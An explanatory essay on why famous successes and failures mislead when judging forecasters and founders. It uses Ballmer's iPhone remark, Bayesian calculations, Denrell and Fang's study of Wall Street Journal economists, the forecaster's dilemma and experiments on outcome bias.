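# Judging forecasters and founders by their famous successes and failures

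## How famous cases distort the picture of a person's record

People tend to judge a forecaster, investor or company founder by a few famous cases, such as a crash the person predicted or a product the person dismissed. These cases are weak evidence of how often the person is right. They became famous because of how they turned out, or because the person was already famous, so they aren't representative of the person's other cases. Better evidence is the person's *record*, meaning everything the person predicted or undertook in a stated field and period, together with the outcomes. A person's famous cases can look much better or much worse than the record.

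### Ballmer and the iPhone

On 29 April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, USA Today published an interview with Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft (Lieberman, 2007). Asked in front of a business-school audience whether he wanted people to feel the passion for Microsoft that they felt for Apple, Ballmer wondered aloud whether he would trade 96% of a market for 4% of it. "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share," he said, repeating "no chance". He called the phone "a $500 subsidized item" and granted that Apple "may make a lot of money". But of the 1.3 billion phones sold, he would "prefer to have our software in 60% or 70% or 80% of them" than to have "2% or 3%, which is what Apple might get".

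The opening sentence has long been quoted without the rest of the answer. Elmer-DeWitt (2008) still printed the whole answer in a round-up of dumb iPhone predictions. Five years later, Laptop Mag's *10 Worst Tech Predictions of All Time* quoted only the "no chance" part and compared it with Apple's 42% share of the American smartphone market. Fortune (2017) ended the quotation just before the words about making a lot of money. TechRadar has since combined the remark with sentences that are not in Lieberman's transcript, and calls it a "staggering misread".

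In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, and Gardner, a journalist, think Ballmer's remark is much harder to grade than its place on such lists suggests. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* (2021) summarises the difficulty. Ballmer never defined "significant", and the short quotation doesn't show whether he meant America or the world, smartphones or all phones. His full answer settles part of this, because the 1.3 billion he mentioned can only be yearly worldwide sales of phones of every kind. Gartner (2014), a research firm that counts phone sales, gives Apple 12.1% of smartphones worldwide in the third quarter of 2013 but only 6.7% of all phones, which is more than double Ballmer's guess but far below 42%.

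The defence has limits, though. Lifeclub's *Superforecasting Summary and Review* calls the forecast more or less correct and adds that Microsoft's software ran on most phones. But Gartner counted Windows on only 8.9 million of the 455.7 million phones that people bought in that quarter, or about 2%, which was the share Ballmer had predicted for Apple. He also gave no date, and how wrong he was depends on the date. IDC (2026) puts Apple at 24.2% of smartphone shipments in the last quarter of 2025. If nine phones in ten are now smartphones, as Gartner expected for 2018, that is over a fifth of all phones, which is significant by any standard. So the forecast was slightly wrong in 2013 and badly wrong by 2025, but it was never as absurd as a comparison with 42% makes it seem.

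Even people who know the argument quote the shortened version. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, a Harvard Business Review article with the same title as the book, cite the shortened sentence as a forecast that left Microsoft no room for other scenarios. Ahir's review of the book, in *Forecasting*, opens by including the remark among those whose outcome is safely known.

### Three filters

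An audience hears about only some of the cases in a person's record. Which ones it hears about depends on who becomes known, which of that person's cases people remember, and which of those a speaker chooses to cite.

*Selection on fame* means choosing people or cases because they are well known. Tetlock and Gardner remark that, with few exceptions, television pundits are not on air for any proven skill at forecasting, though they can certainly tell a story with conviction. They contrast Tom Friedman, a celebrated New York Times columnist whose accuracy nobody has rigorously tested, with Bill Flack, a retired Department of Agriculture worker in Nebraska. Flack has answered roughly three hundred questions about world events, and independent observers dated and scored every answer. His results are excellent, but hardly anyone has heard of him. Fame can also come from luck. Pundits make so many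 predictions that, as Cato Unbound puts it, "a few are bound to be bull's eyes". Someone who becomes known for a lucky prediction looks better than their record justifies. Selection on fame can also make people who were already famous look worse than their record justifies, because their mistakes get more attention. Plenty of people must have doubted the iPhone in 2007, but editors still quote Ballmer because he ran Microsoft.

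People then forget most of a famous person's other predictions. In the same interview, Ballmer guaranteed that the next version of Windows would not take four or five years. PCR, a trade publication, led its story with that promise and put the iPhone second. The promise held. Fortune (2009) was already expecting Windows 7 that autumn, two and a half years after the interview. Ballmer also said that television, newspapers and magazines would all move to the internet and be funded by advertising. He was largely right about the move and less so about the advertising. Neither forecast appears on lists of famous predictions. Ballmer's own recollection has shifted too. In MacRumors (2016), he says the iPhone was too expensive until Apple got the price built into the monthly phone bill, but in 2007 he had described the phone as already subsidized.

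People also remember bold wording better, which hurts those who speak plainly. Tetlock (2016) shows in *How Much Better Can We Get* that people take "it might happen" to mean anything from 9% to 64%, and "a real possibility" to mean anything from 22% to 89%. If Ballmer had said that the iPhone might struggle, no outcome could have put him on a worst-predictions list, but the remark would have been useless to anyone deciding what to do about Apple.

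Finally, speakers choose which cases to mention. Friedman's fans say that he "nailed the Arab Spring" and his critics that he "screwed up on the 2003 invasion of Iraq". Both can be right, but neither case shows how accurate he is overall. The effect is easiest to see when the full set of forecasts is available. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, prints the best-rated and worst-rated items from a list of technical forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which a panel had graded one by one. The best include the pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to home receivers, and the worst include human hibernation lasting months or years. A lecturer could make Kahn and Wiener look like prophets or cranks using only genuine quotations. Speakers may also repeat false quotations. Phan (2022), in *10 really bad business / tech predictions*,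 looked for the original sources of quotations in lists of bad predictions and had to keep a separate list of well-known ones that are untrue.

### What a count changes

Suppose forecaster A makes 200 bold calls and gets 10 right, while forecaster B makes 20 and gets 6 right. A has the longer list of hits, but A's *hit rate*, the share of a person's resolved predictions or ventures that succeeded, is 10/200 = 5%, while B's is 6/20 = 30%. A hostile writer could list misses instead, 190 for A and 14 for B. That comparison happens to favor the better forecaster, but the method is no better, because someone who got half of 2,000 calls right would have 1,000 misses. The reader needs the total number of calls to interpret either list.

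B's figure comes from only six hits in 20 calls, so it is rough. If the calls are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run hit rate is about 12% to 54% for B and 2% to 9% for A. The intervals do not overlap, so B's lead is unlikely to be luck, but B's calls might have been easier. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs among comparable people or cases. If A was calling upsets that happen one time in a hundred, a 5% hit rate is five times the base rate and rather impressive, while if B was picking favourites that win half the time, 30% is below the base rate of 50%.

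Suppose 1,024 people with no skill each guess ten fair coin flips. Each person has a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right, so the expected number of perfect records is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. About ten more people will get nine right, and somebody will probably get all ten wrong. If a reporter interviews only a perfect guesser, readers get a true story about a thousand-to-one event, but how much it should raise their opinion of the guesser depends on how many others were playing.

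If the champion of a coin-guessing contest guesses ten more flips, the expected number correct is five. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which people picked for an extreme result tend to land closer to the average next time, because the luck that helped produce the result does not carry over. The more luck contributes, the larger the shift. If results in one period have a correlation r with results in the next, the usual linear estimate is that a person's next result will be r times as far from the average as the present one. For coin guessing, r is zero. For the Good Judgment Project, the team of volunteer forecasters that Tetlock co-led, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of the "superforecasters" (the top 2%) kept their place. A top scorer should therefore on average keep about two thirds of their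 lead. This is strong evidence of skill, but a single top year still overstates that skill.

A hit rate treats every call as a yes or no. When a forecaster gives probabilities, the first thing to check is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a meteorologist announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecasts were poorly calibrated. If Ballmer meant "no chance" literally, his forecast was unusual in that a single event could refute it, since something with a probability of zero should never happen. Forecasting researchers also use the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7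 − 1)² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, so lower is better. Some sources, including Shortform, use an older version for yes-or-no questions that doubles these numbers and runs from 0 to 2.

### Five errors that are easy to confuse

*Selection on outcome* means choosing which cases to study by how they turned out. For example, a business writer might interview the founders of twenty very successful companies, learn that most of them refused an early offer to sell, and advise readers to refuse as well. The writer has not interviewed the founders who refused and then went bankrupt.

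*Survivorship bias* occurs when failures drop out of view without anyone choosing to leave them out. For example, if an investor averages the past returns of every fund on sale today, the average will be too high because management companies have already closed their worst funds. The investor may not know that any funds are missing.

Both of these faults are in the sample, and they would mislead even a calm reasoner who did not know how the sample came about. The other three errors arise in the judge's own thinking and can occur even with complete data.

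*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a result was once people know it. In 2011, four years after Ballmer's interview, the research firms IDC, Gartner and IHS all expected Windows Phone to overtake Apple's system by 2015, according to Laptop Mag, though the iPhone's success over Microsoft's phones now seems obvious. By late 2014, Gartner put Windows at 3.0% of smartphones and Apple at 12.7%.

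*Outcome bias*, which psychologists have measured in experiments, is the habit of judging a decision by its result when the result depended partly on chance. For example, two neighbours with identical houses and the same flood risk turn down the same insurance policy. The river floods only one of the houses, and people in town call its owner reckless and the other owner thrifty. They can do this even if they remember the odds correctly, so outcome bias need not involve hindsight bias.

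The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a plane crash fills the news, a traveller might drive a thousand kilometres instead of flying, even though driving is more dangerous. People likewise overestimate how often a forecaster blunders when three famous blunders come easily to mind.

### Predicting and building

A person's *predictive record* is how their statements about the future turned out, and their *execution record* is how the ventures or projects they ran turned out. Lists of bad predictions include many people with good execution records. Martin Cooper, whom Laptop Mag credits as the father of the cell phone, said in 1981 that cellular phones would not replace wired ones. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring computers into a local network, predicted in a column that the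 internet would collapse in 1996. He later blended the column and ate it in public. Ballmer told Lieberman that he had been first or second in command while Microsoft grew from 30 people to 77,000. His execution record also includes failures. In 2010, according to eWeek, he told a conference that Microsoft had been ahead in phones but was now "No. 5 in the market".

A person's forecasting record and business record can differ for several reasons. A forecaster's score usually gives each question about the same weight, whereas a founder or investor can fail nine times and still come out far ahead if the tenth venture is large enough. Forecasting and leadership can also call for different temperaments. Tetlock and Gardner find that good forecasters are open-minded and above all self-critical, and they devote a chapter to the tension between that kind of judgment and effective leadership. Ballmer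 told Lieberman that people should question the assumptions before a company sets its course, but that afterwards "you really don't want a cacophony". Executives also talk in order to sell, so their predictions may not be their honest estimates. Phan observes that many of the notorious predictions, including Ballmer's, came from people "talking their own book", that is, promoting their own side of the market.

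Builders can also make their own forecasts come true, which outside forecasters usually can't do. When Ballmer guaranteed that the next Windows would arrive in under four years, he was running the company that had to ship it, so this forgotten forecast reflects his ability to execute at least as much as his ability to predict.

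## What one striking success or failure can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one famous hit or miss should change an opinion of the person behind it. Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold call, such as predicting a market crash, a takeover or an upset election result. Twenty of them are skilled, and their calls come true 30% of the time. The other 980 have no particular skill, and their calls come true 5% of the time. On average, 6 of the skilled people and 49 of the others will be right. Of the 55 people with a famous hit, only 6, about 11%, are skilled.

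The calculation is quicker in odds. Before any call comes due, the odds that a given caller is skilled are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A skilled caller is six times as likely to score a hit as an unskilled one (30% against 5%), so a hit multiplies the odds by six and makes them 6 to 49. A second, independent hit makes them 36 to 49, a chance of about 42%. Skill becomes the more likely explanation only after a third hit.

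A miss is much weaker evidence than a hit, because nearly everyone who makes bold calls misses most of them. Skilled callers miss 70% of the time and unskilled ones 95%, so a miss multiplies the odds of skill by 70/95, or about 0.74, and the chance of skill falls from 2% to about 1.5%. It takes about six misses to cancel one hit.

| What is known about the caller | Chance that the caller is skilled |
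|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| One call, a miss | 1.5% |
| One call, a hit | 11% |
| Seven calls, one hit | 1.9% |
| Two calls, both hits | 42% |
| Ten calls, at least one hit | 4.7% |

### What the 11% depends on

How much one hit proves depends heavily on the base rate of skill. If 200 of the 1,000 callers were skilled, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and one hit would raise a caller's chance of being skilled to 60%. Nobody knows the true base rate for market pundits or company founders, so we can only estimate that chance as a range, often a wide one.

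What a success proves also depends heavily on how many times likelier a strong candidate is to succeed than a weak one. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) points out that the ratio of the two chances matters, not the difference between them. In its example, half of the strong candidates succeed and only 5% of the weak ones do. With 100 of each, 50 of the 55 successes belong to strong candidates, so a success raises the chance that a candidate is strong from 50% to 91%. If the task is easier, and 95% of the strong and 50% of the weak succeed, the gap is still 45 percentage points, but a success raises that chance only to about 66%.

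One achievement can prove a lot in some fields. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) contrasts stock trading with the Olympic 100 metres. No slow runner wins that race by luck, because nobody without the skill qualifies. In trading and in start-ups, he says, results vary so much for reasons other than skill that largely unskilled people sometimes get rich.

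The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose careful engineers lose one bridge in 10,000 and careless engineers lose one in 100. A collapse then multiplies the odds that the engineer was careless by 100. If 2% of engineers are careless, one collapse raises the chance to about 67%. A failed bold forecast is much weaker evidence of poor skill, because skilled people make plenty of those too. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. Their judgment was probably sensible given what anyone knew at the time, and it drew attention later only because the acts became famous. A miss counts much more against a forecaster who claimed near-certainty, as Ballmer did with "no chance", than against one who made a long-shot forecast.

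The 11% figure is also correct only if each person made a single call. Famous people have usually made many, and the audience hears about the one that worked. If everyone in the example makes ten calls, 97% of the skilled people will have at least one hit, but so will 40% of the unskilled. Learning that someone has a hit among ten calls then raises the chance that they are skilled only to 4.7%. If the unskilled people make fifty calls each while the skilled still make ten, 92% of the unskilled have a hit, and the chance of skill is 2.1%, about what it was before the hit was known.

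The 42% for two hits holds only if the first success did not help cause the second. For founders and investors it often does, since a first success attracts money, staff and better offers. Denrell and colleagues give an example in which strong agents first succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 40%, and an early success raises those chances to 70% and 59.5%. An agent who succeeds twice then has a 64% chance of being strong, compared with 69% if the first success had not changed the odds of the second. They also describe conditions in which a failure followed by a success is a better sign that an agent is strong than two successes are. If an early failure leaves strong agents with a 50% chance of succeeding next and weak ones with only 5%, an agent who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being strong.

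Their data on Canadian hockey fit this. Among players who reached the National Hockey League, those the Junior League had at first passed over scored more points and earned higher salaries than those it had picked. Denrell and Liu (2012) argued that an extreme success can even be a less reliable sign of skill than a moderate one, because it suggests that one lucky break led to the next.

### People who react too strongly

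In the opening example, a hit always counts in the caller's favour, even if only slightly. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, go further, arguing that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. They support this claim with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of published economic forecasts.

In the model, a forecaster who takes all the available information into account seldom predicts an extreme outcome, because such outcomes are rare. A forecaster who overreacts to a signal, such as a gut feeling or one vivid piece of news, predicts them far more often. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from NYU's Stern business school, where Fang teaches, warns that an audience that doesn't understand this may end up giving its forecaster-of-the-year awards to "a procession of cranks".

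Suppose the amount by which next year's inflation differs from normal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Every forecaster receives a signal equal to the true value plus a random error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the signal is therefore error, and the best forecast is half of the signal. A careful forecaster reports that half, while an overreacting forecaster reports the whole signal. If any value above 2 counts as extreme, the true value is extreme about 2.3% of the time.

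Over 10,000 forecasts, the overreacting forecaster predicts an extreme value about 786 times and is correct in about 145 of those cases. The careful forecaster predicts one only about 23 times and is correct in about 14. The overreacting forecaster therefore has about ten times as many striking hits, despite having twice the average squared error. If an audience initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either type, one correct extreme forecast should lower its probability that the forecaster is the careful one from 50% to about 9%.

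So a hit is evidence of skill in the opening example and evidence against it in the second, because the examples differ in how often each type of forecaster makes bold calls. In the opening example everyone makes them equally often, so the more skilled forecasters get more hits. In the second, the better forecaster is right on 61% of bold calls and the overreacting forecaster on 18%, but the better forecaster makes so few that the overreacting one still gets most of the hits. An audience that knows only about the famous hit can't see that difference in hit rates.

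Denrell and Fang's model assumes that people overreact to evidence. In an experiment, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, and that less experienced subjects misjudged more. The model's assumption therefore looks safest where signals are weak, as in forecasting inflation or the next hit product. Where the evidence is strong and most people infer too little from it, someone who makes a bold call may simply have read the evidence correctly.

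In the two laboratory experiments, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, according to the Harvard Business Review. Denrell adds that personality seemed to drive the wild predictions in the laboratory, where participants had no television audience to please. Outside the laboratory there are other reasons to be bold. A sports pundit, for example, gains more from an outrageous pick that attracts viewers than from a correct but dull one. This is also why Denrell and Fang turned to forecasts in the Wall Street Journal, whose forecasters, he says, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions.

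### The Wall Street Journal economists

Every six months the Wall Street Journal surveyed about 50 economists, asking them to forecast figures such as gross national product, unemployment and inflation. Freakonomics, a podcast about economics, reports that Fang audited seven consecutive surveys. They ran from July 2002 to July 2005, according to Keohane's Boston Globe article *That guy who called the big one?* (2011). Denrell and Fang called a value extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average forecast. If the average inflation forecast was 2.5%, anything above 3% or below 2% was extreme. They compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with that economist's accuracy across all forecasts.

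The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters in general. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst forecasting record by far, missing the actual figures by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the other experts. The most accurate forecasters overall stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

Denrell and Fang illustrate this with Sung Won Sohn, then head of Hanmi Financial. Sohn visited a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluded that there must be money out there. He raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while others expected inflation to fall. He was right and placed first in the survey. In the two preceding periods (Keohane calls them years), he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

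Sohn's two poor rankings prove little on their own. If the rankings were pure chance, an economist would finish 43rd or lower about 24% of the time and would do so twice in a row about 6% of the time, so we would expect about three of the 55 to do it. Denrell and Fang also picked Sohn for the contrast between his rankings. Their argument rests on the comparison across all the economists, which Sohn only illustrates.

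Keohane's article shows how easily a critic can make the error he is describing. His main example is Nouriel Roubini, a New York University economist who told the International Monetary Fund in 2006 that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. Keohane lists three of Roubini's later misses, including forecasts that in 2009 the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 and oil would stay below $40. The index closed that year above 1,115, and oil ended it just under $80. These misses are real, but Keohane does not report how many predictions Roubini made or how the rest turned out. With the numbers from the opening example, one hit and three misses would still leave the chance of skill at 4.7%, more than double the starting figure.

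The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock-market crash every year. She had been right twice in the previous fifteen years and talked about it a lot, and Levitt had to remind her of the other thirteen. Someone who predicts a crash every year will catch every crash, but the share of their predictions that come true will equal the base rate of crashes, here 2 in 15, or about 13%.

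### How far to trust the finding

A reviewer on Daily Speculations, a website about markets and trading, criticizes the Wall Street Journal analysis partly for covering only three years and using data that were years old when the article appeared. The reviewer also suspects that Denrell and Fang chose a period that suited them. No evidence supports that suspicion, but the short period is a real weakness. Seven surveys cover few separate economic surprises, and the economists in each survey were all forecasting the same ones. If inflation came in higher than most of them expected for a few surveys in a row, economists who habitually forecast high would score several extreme hits from what was really one event. Fifty economists over seven surveys therefore provide far less evidence than 350 independent tests would.

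The reviewer also objects to the measure, which counts how often an economist's forecast was extreme when the outcome was extreme. The reviewer had worked on many forecasting studies and had never seen it before. The measure had a correlation of 0.53 with average forecast error, which the reviewer thinks arises almost automatically, because people who forecast far from the average will naturally have bigger errors.

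Denrell and Fang claim that a habit of extreme forecasting produces both the striking hits and the large errors, which is largely true. Anyone who goes by the hits will therefore tend to pick people with large errors. Arithmetic doesn't guarantee this link, since each correct extreme forecast lowers its author's average error. But the correlation doesn't show how reliable the link is for a given person. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation in accuracy between economists, so some who correctly predicted extremes may also have been accurate overall. A stronger test would identify the economists with extreme hits in one period and measure their errors in a later one.

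The 20% threshold is another complication, because it counts small differences as extreme when the expected value is low. If the panel expects an interest rate of 1%, a forecast of 1.25% is extreme, but if it expects unemployment of 6%, a forecast has to pass 7.2%. Many of these extreme events were therefore nothing like the crash of 2008. The finding is about economists whose forecasts were well outside the consensus. Applying it to someone who predicted a once-in-a-generation crisis requires a further inference, which the model supports better than the data do.

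Bold forecasts sometimes reflect real knowledge. In *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?*, Michel and Pandes (2012) studied stock analysts whose earnings forecasts were higher than their peers'. For the fifth of firms with the highest relative forecasts, the consensus earnings forecast was 30% more accurate than for the lowest fifth, and the firms with higher relative forecasts beat the others on the stock market by 11.2% a year. Analysts study particular companies closely and may have information that share prices don't yet reflect. But this result is an average across many forecasts, so it doesn't show that any single bold forecast was based on real knowledge.

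Denrell goes further than the evidence when he tells the Harvard Business Review that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all. He adds that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. That is true in the opening example, where the chance of skill after two hits is 42%, but the hits have still raised that chance about twentyfold. How strongly a bold hit indicates skill depends on the field and the number of attempts, and a hit can even be evidence against skill. Denrell is more measured about Nate Silver, the statistician who called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 American presidential election. He thinks Silver is a good predictor, and notes that Silver was mostly saying what many others were saying, with more precision.

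### Scoring only the disasters

Denrell and Fang's measure covers only occasions when something extreme happened. Journalists and the public judge forecasters in much the same way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards alarmists even if everyone scores the forecasts honestly.

Suppose floods occur on 10 of 100 days, and one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood every day while another gives 90%. On a flood day, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, so the second forecaster looks much better after each flood. On a dry day the scores are reversed. Over all 100 days, the first forecaster averages (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01)/100 = 0.09 and the second averages (10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.81)/100 = 0.73, about eight times as high.

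The rule also changes what a sensible forecaster should say. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is q and announces p. If every day counts, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by announcing what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. If only flood days count, the expected score is just the first term, q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p is 1, whatever the forecaster believes. The forecaster must then choose between honesty and a good reputation, which is the dilemma of the title.

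Lerch and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An uninformed forecaster always says zero. An "extremist" also knows the predictable part but deliberately makes a gross error by adding 2.5 to it every time.

| Average squared error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
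|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed forecaster | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist is about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster, but on the highest 5% the extremist does best. The perfect forecaster looks bad there because nobody could have foreseen most of what made those outcomes extreme. When the outcome was 3, the perfect forecaster had predicted 1 on average, and no honest forecaster with the same information could have done better.

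The public has punished forecasters on the basis of one striking failure. Lerch and colleagues recall the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. Italian authorities put six scientists and a government official on trial for not warning the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. Whatever the seven did or failed to do, a reader can't judge a forecast of low risk from one earthquake. Judging it requires looking at all the occasions on which seismologists considered the risk low, including those when no earthquake followed. If courts look only at the earthquakes, the safest course for a seismologist is to warn constantly, which makes the warnings useless.

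Lerch and colleagues trace the complaint to Jakob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory, who argued in 1713 that even the most foolish prediction can win praise when a rare event happens to occur. Bernoulli was quoting a 1607 epigram by John Owen, in which a fool's bad advice happens to work out and people declare him wise.

Real forecasts show the effect as well. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation for each quarter from the start of 1985 to the middle of 2011. They scored the models with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity. Over all quarters, a model that lets its own coefficients and volatility drift over time was the best of the four for both growth and inflation. For inflation in the current quarter it scored 0.143, against 0.167 for a simpler model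 with fixed coefficients. (Lower is better.)

Lerch and colleagues then scored only the extreme quarters, about one in ten, when growth was very low or inflation very high, and the ranking changed. For growth, the simple model came first, narrowly for the current quarter (0.654 against 0.659) and more clearly a year ahead (0.870 against 0.970). For inflation, the drifting model also fell behind the simple one, at 0.236 against 0.214 for the current quarter. They call the simple model the best for inflation too, but in their own figures a third model was ahead in three of the four comparisons. That model had been worse than the simple one over all quarters.

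On the extreme quarters, all four models also appear to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is not credible. With only about ten extreme quarters per variable, the exact order of the models means little, but the result shows how badly an evaluation can mislead when it looks only at selected outcomes.

The dilemma weakens when events are easier to predict. Suppose a third flood forecaster, with good river gauges, says 95% on the days when a flood comes and 1% on the other days. On flood days this forecaster scores 0.0025, which beats the alarmist's 0.01 even though those days favor the alarmist. Lerch and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where the extremist wins on the extreme cases only if the predictable part of the outcome is small. Their main examples of fields where it is small are macroeconomics and seismology, where a few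 spectacular calls can make a forecaster famous.

They recommend scoring every case. A reader who cares mainly about disasters can use scoring rules that give extremes more weight but still count the days without a disaster.

### Starting from the forecast

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows that sorting cases by any outcome, not only an extreme one, can make an accurate forecaster look biased. His example is a supermarket that forecasts the sales of thousands of products. If we take the products that sold a certain number of units in a day, say 1,234, even good forecasts for them generally won't average 1,234, though many people would expect them to.

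Suppose a smaller shop has 2,000 products. Half sell one unit a day on average and half sell three, with ordinary random variation from day to day, and the shop's forecasts are exactly 1 and 3. On a typical day, about 418 products sell nothing, and their average forecast is about 1.2. About 51 products sell six units, and their average forecast is just under 3. The forecasts match the true averages, but a manager who sorts products by that day's sales will conclude that they run too high for slow products and far too low for popular ones. Any forecast above zero will be too high for a product that sells nothing that day, even if it is the correct average.

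Tichy advises sorting by the forecast and then looking at what happened, and the same applies to judging people. Checking a person's calibration requires starting from what they said and asking how often things turned out that way. This takes more work than asking who foresaw the 2008 crash, the iPhone or the Arab Spring, because somebody has to collect the forecasts that nobody remembers. But starting from such events sorts people by outcome, and those who pass will include many who are always predicting upheaval.

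The same problem arises in weather forecasting. Earlier research had found that artificial-intelligence (AI) weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and did so by more when the records were broken by wider margins. The researchers concluded that such models could not extrapolate beyond the weather in their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the pattern alone doesn't support this conclusion. The earlier models each produced a single forecast, trained to be close to the average of the possible outcomes. Even an ideal forecast of the average will fall short on days picked because they turned out extreme, and the shortfall will grow with the margin by which those days broke the record.

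Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four newer AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes with the European weather centre's leading physics-based ensemble, a set of many simulations from slightly different starting points. They defined a record for each place and calendar month using data from 1979 to 2021, then scored forecasts for 2022 over land. One score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the record but counts every case, including days when no record fell, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses. The other counts only the cases in which a record fell.

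Scoring forecasts only on the cases where an extreme event happened can reverse the ranking they get when every case is scored. For heat two days ahead, at a threshold well beyond the old records, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 60.9% better than the physics-based system across all cases. On the 28 cases in which the heat passed that threshold, it scored 17.9% worse. The physics-based system had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, which improved its score on those 28 cases but made its score much worse on the rest. WeatherNext 2 had forecast it about two thirds as often as it occurred.

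This doesn't mean WeatherNext 2 is good at forecasting extreme heat itself. Nearly all of its advantage near the old records came from fewer false alarms, and further beyond them it did worse than its rival on the extreme cases. There were also only 28 cases, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The AI systems may also have had an advantage because they had trained on the dataset the old records came from. The result was clearer for cold spells. At the same distance beyond the records and two days ahead, all four AI systems did better than the physics-based one over all cases, and they also lost less when the record cold really came.

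## Experiments on how people judge selected results

People judging a forecaster by a famous hit should consider how much luck was involved and how many misses they haven't heard about. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, using tasks in which the experimenter knows the right answer. Some experiments ask participants to judge the same decision with different outcomes. Others hide part of the evidence, often by a rule that the participants know, and test whether they allow for what is missing.

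### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, paid 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would end the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average rating was 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

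Outcomes deserve some weight when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a patient's death suggests that the warning signs were bad. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this justification by stating the odds, and in another experiment they did so more thoroughly by having 40 students rate gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one of these, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Students rated his choice of the safe $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

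Their last experiment comes closest to testing how people judge a person. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who chose between two decks of cards for both of them. They would each win $20 if the next card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mixture in the other. The partner used each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. The students then stated whether they would let the partner go on choosing, and at what price. Of the 56 who read about two wins, 18 became more willing to let the partner choose and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

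In half of the cases, the losing partner had reasoned better than the winning one. Both started with the unknown deck and then switched, which is more reasonable after drawing a black card than after a red one. The stakes were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with their own $20. But the students were all taking Baron's course on thinking and decision-making, which one might expect to make them less prone to the error.

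*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap is larger than in the original experiment, where students who saw both endings often remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The 2023 study used only one of the original scenarios, though. It also had no group that read the case without an ending, so its data can't separate the credit people give for a success from the blame they give for a failure.

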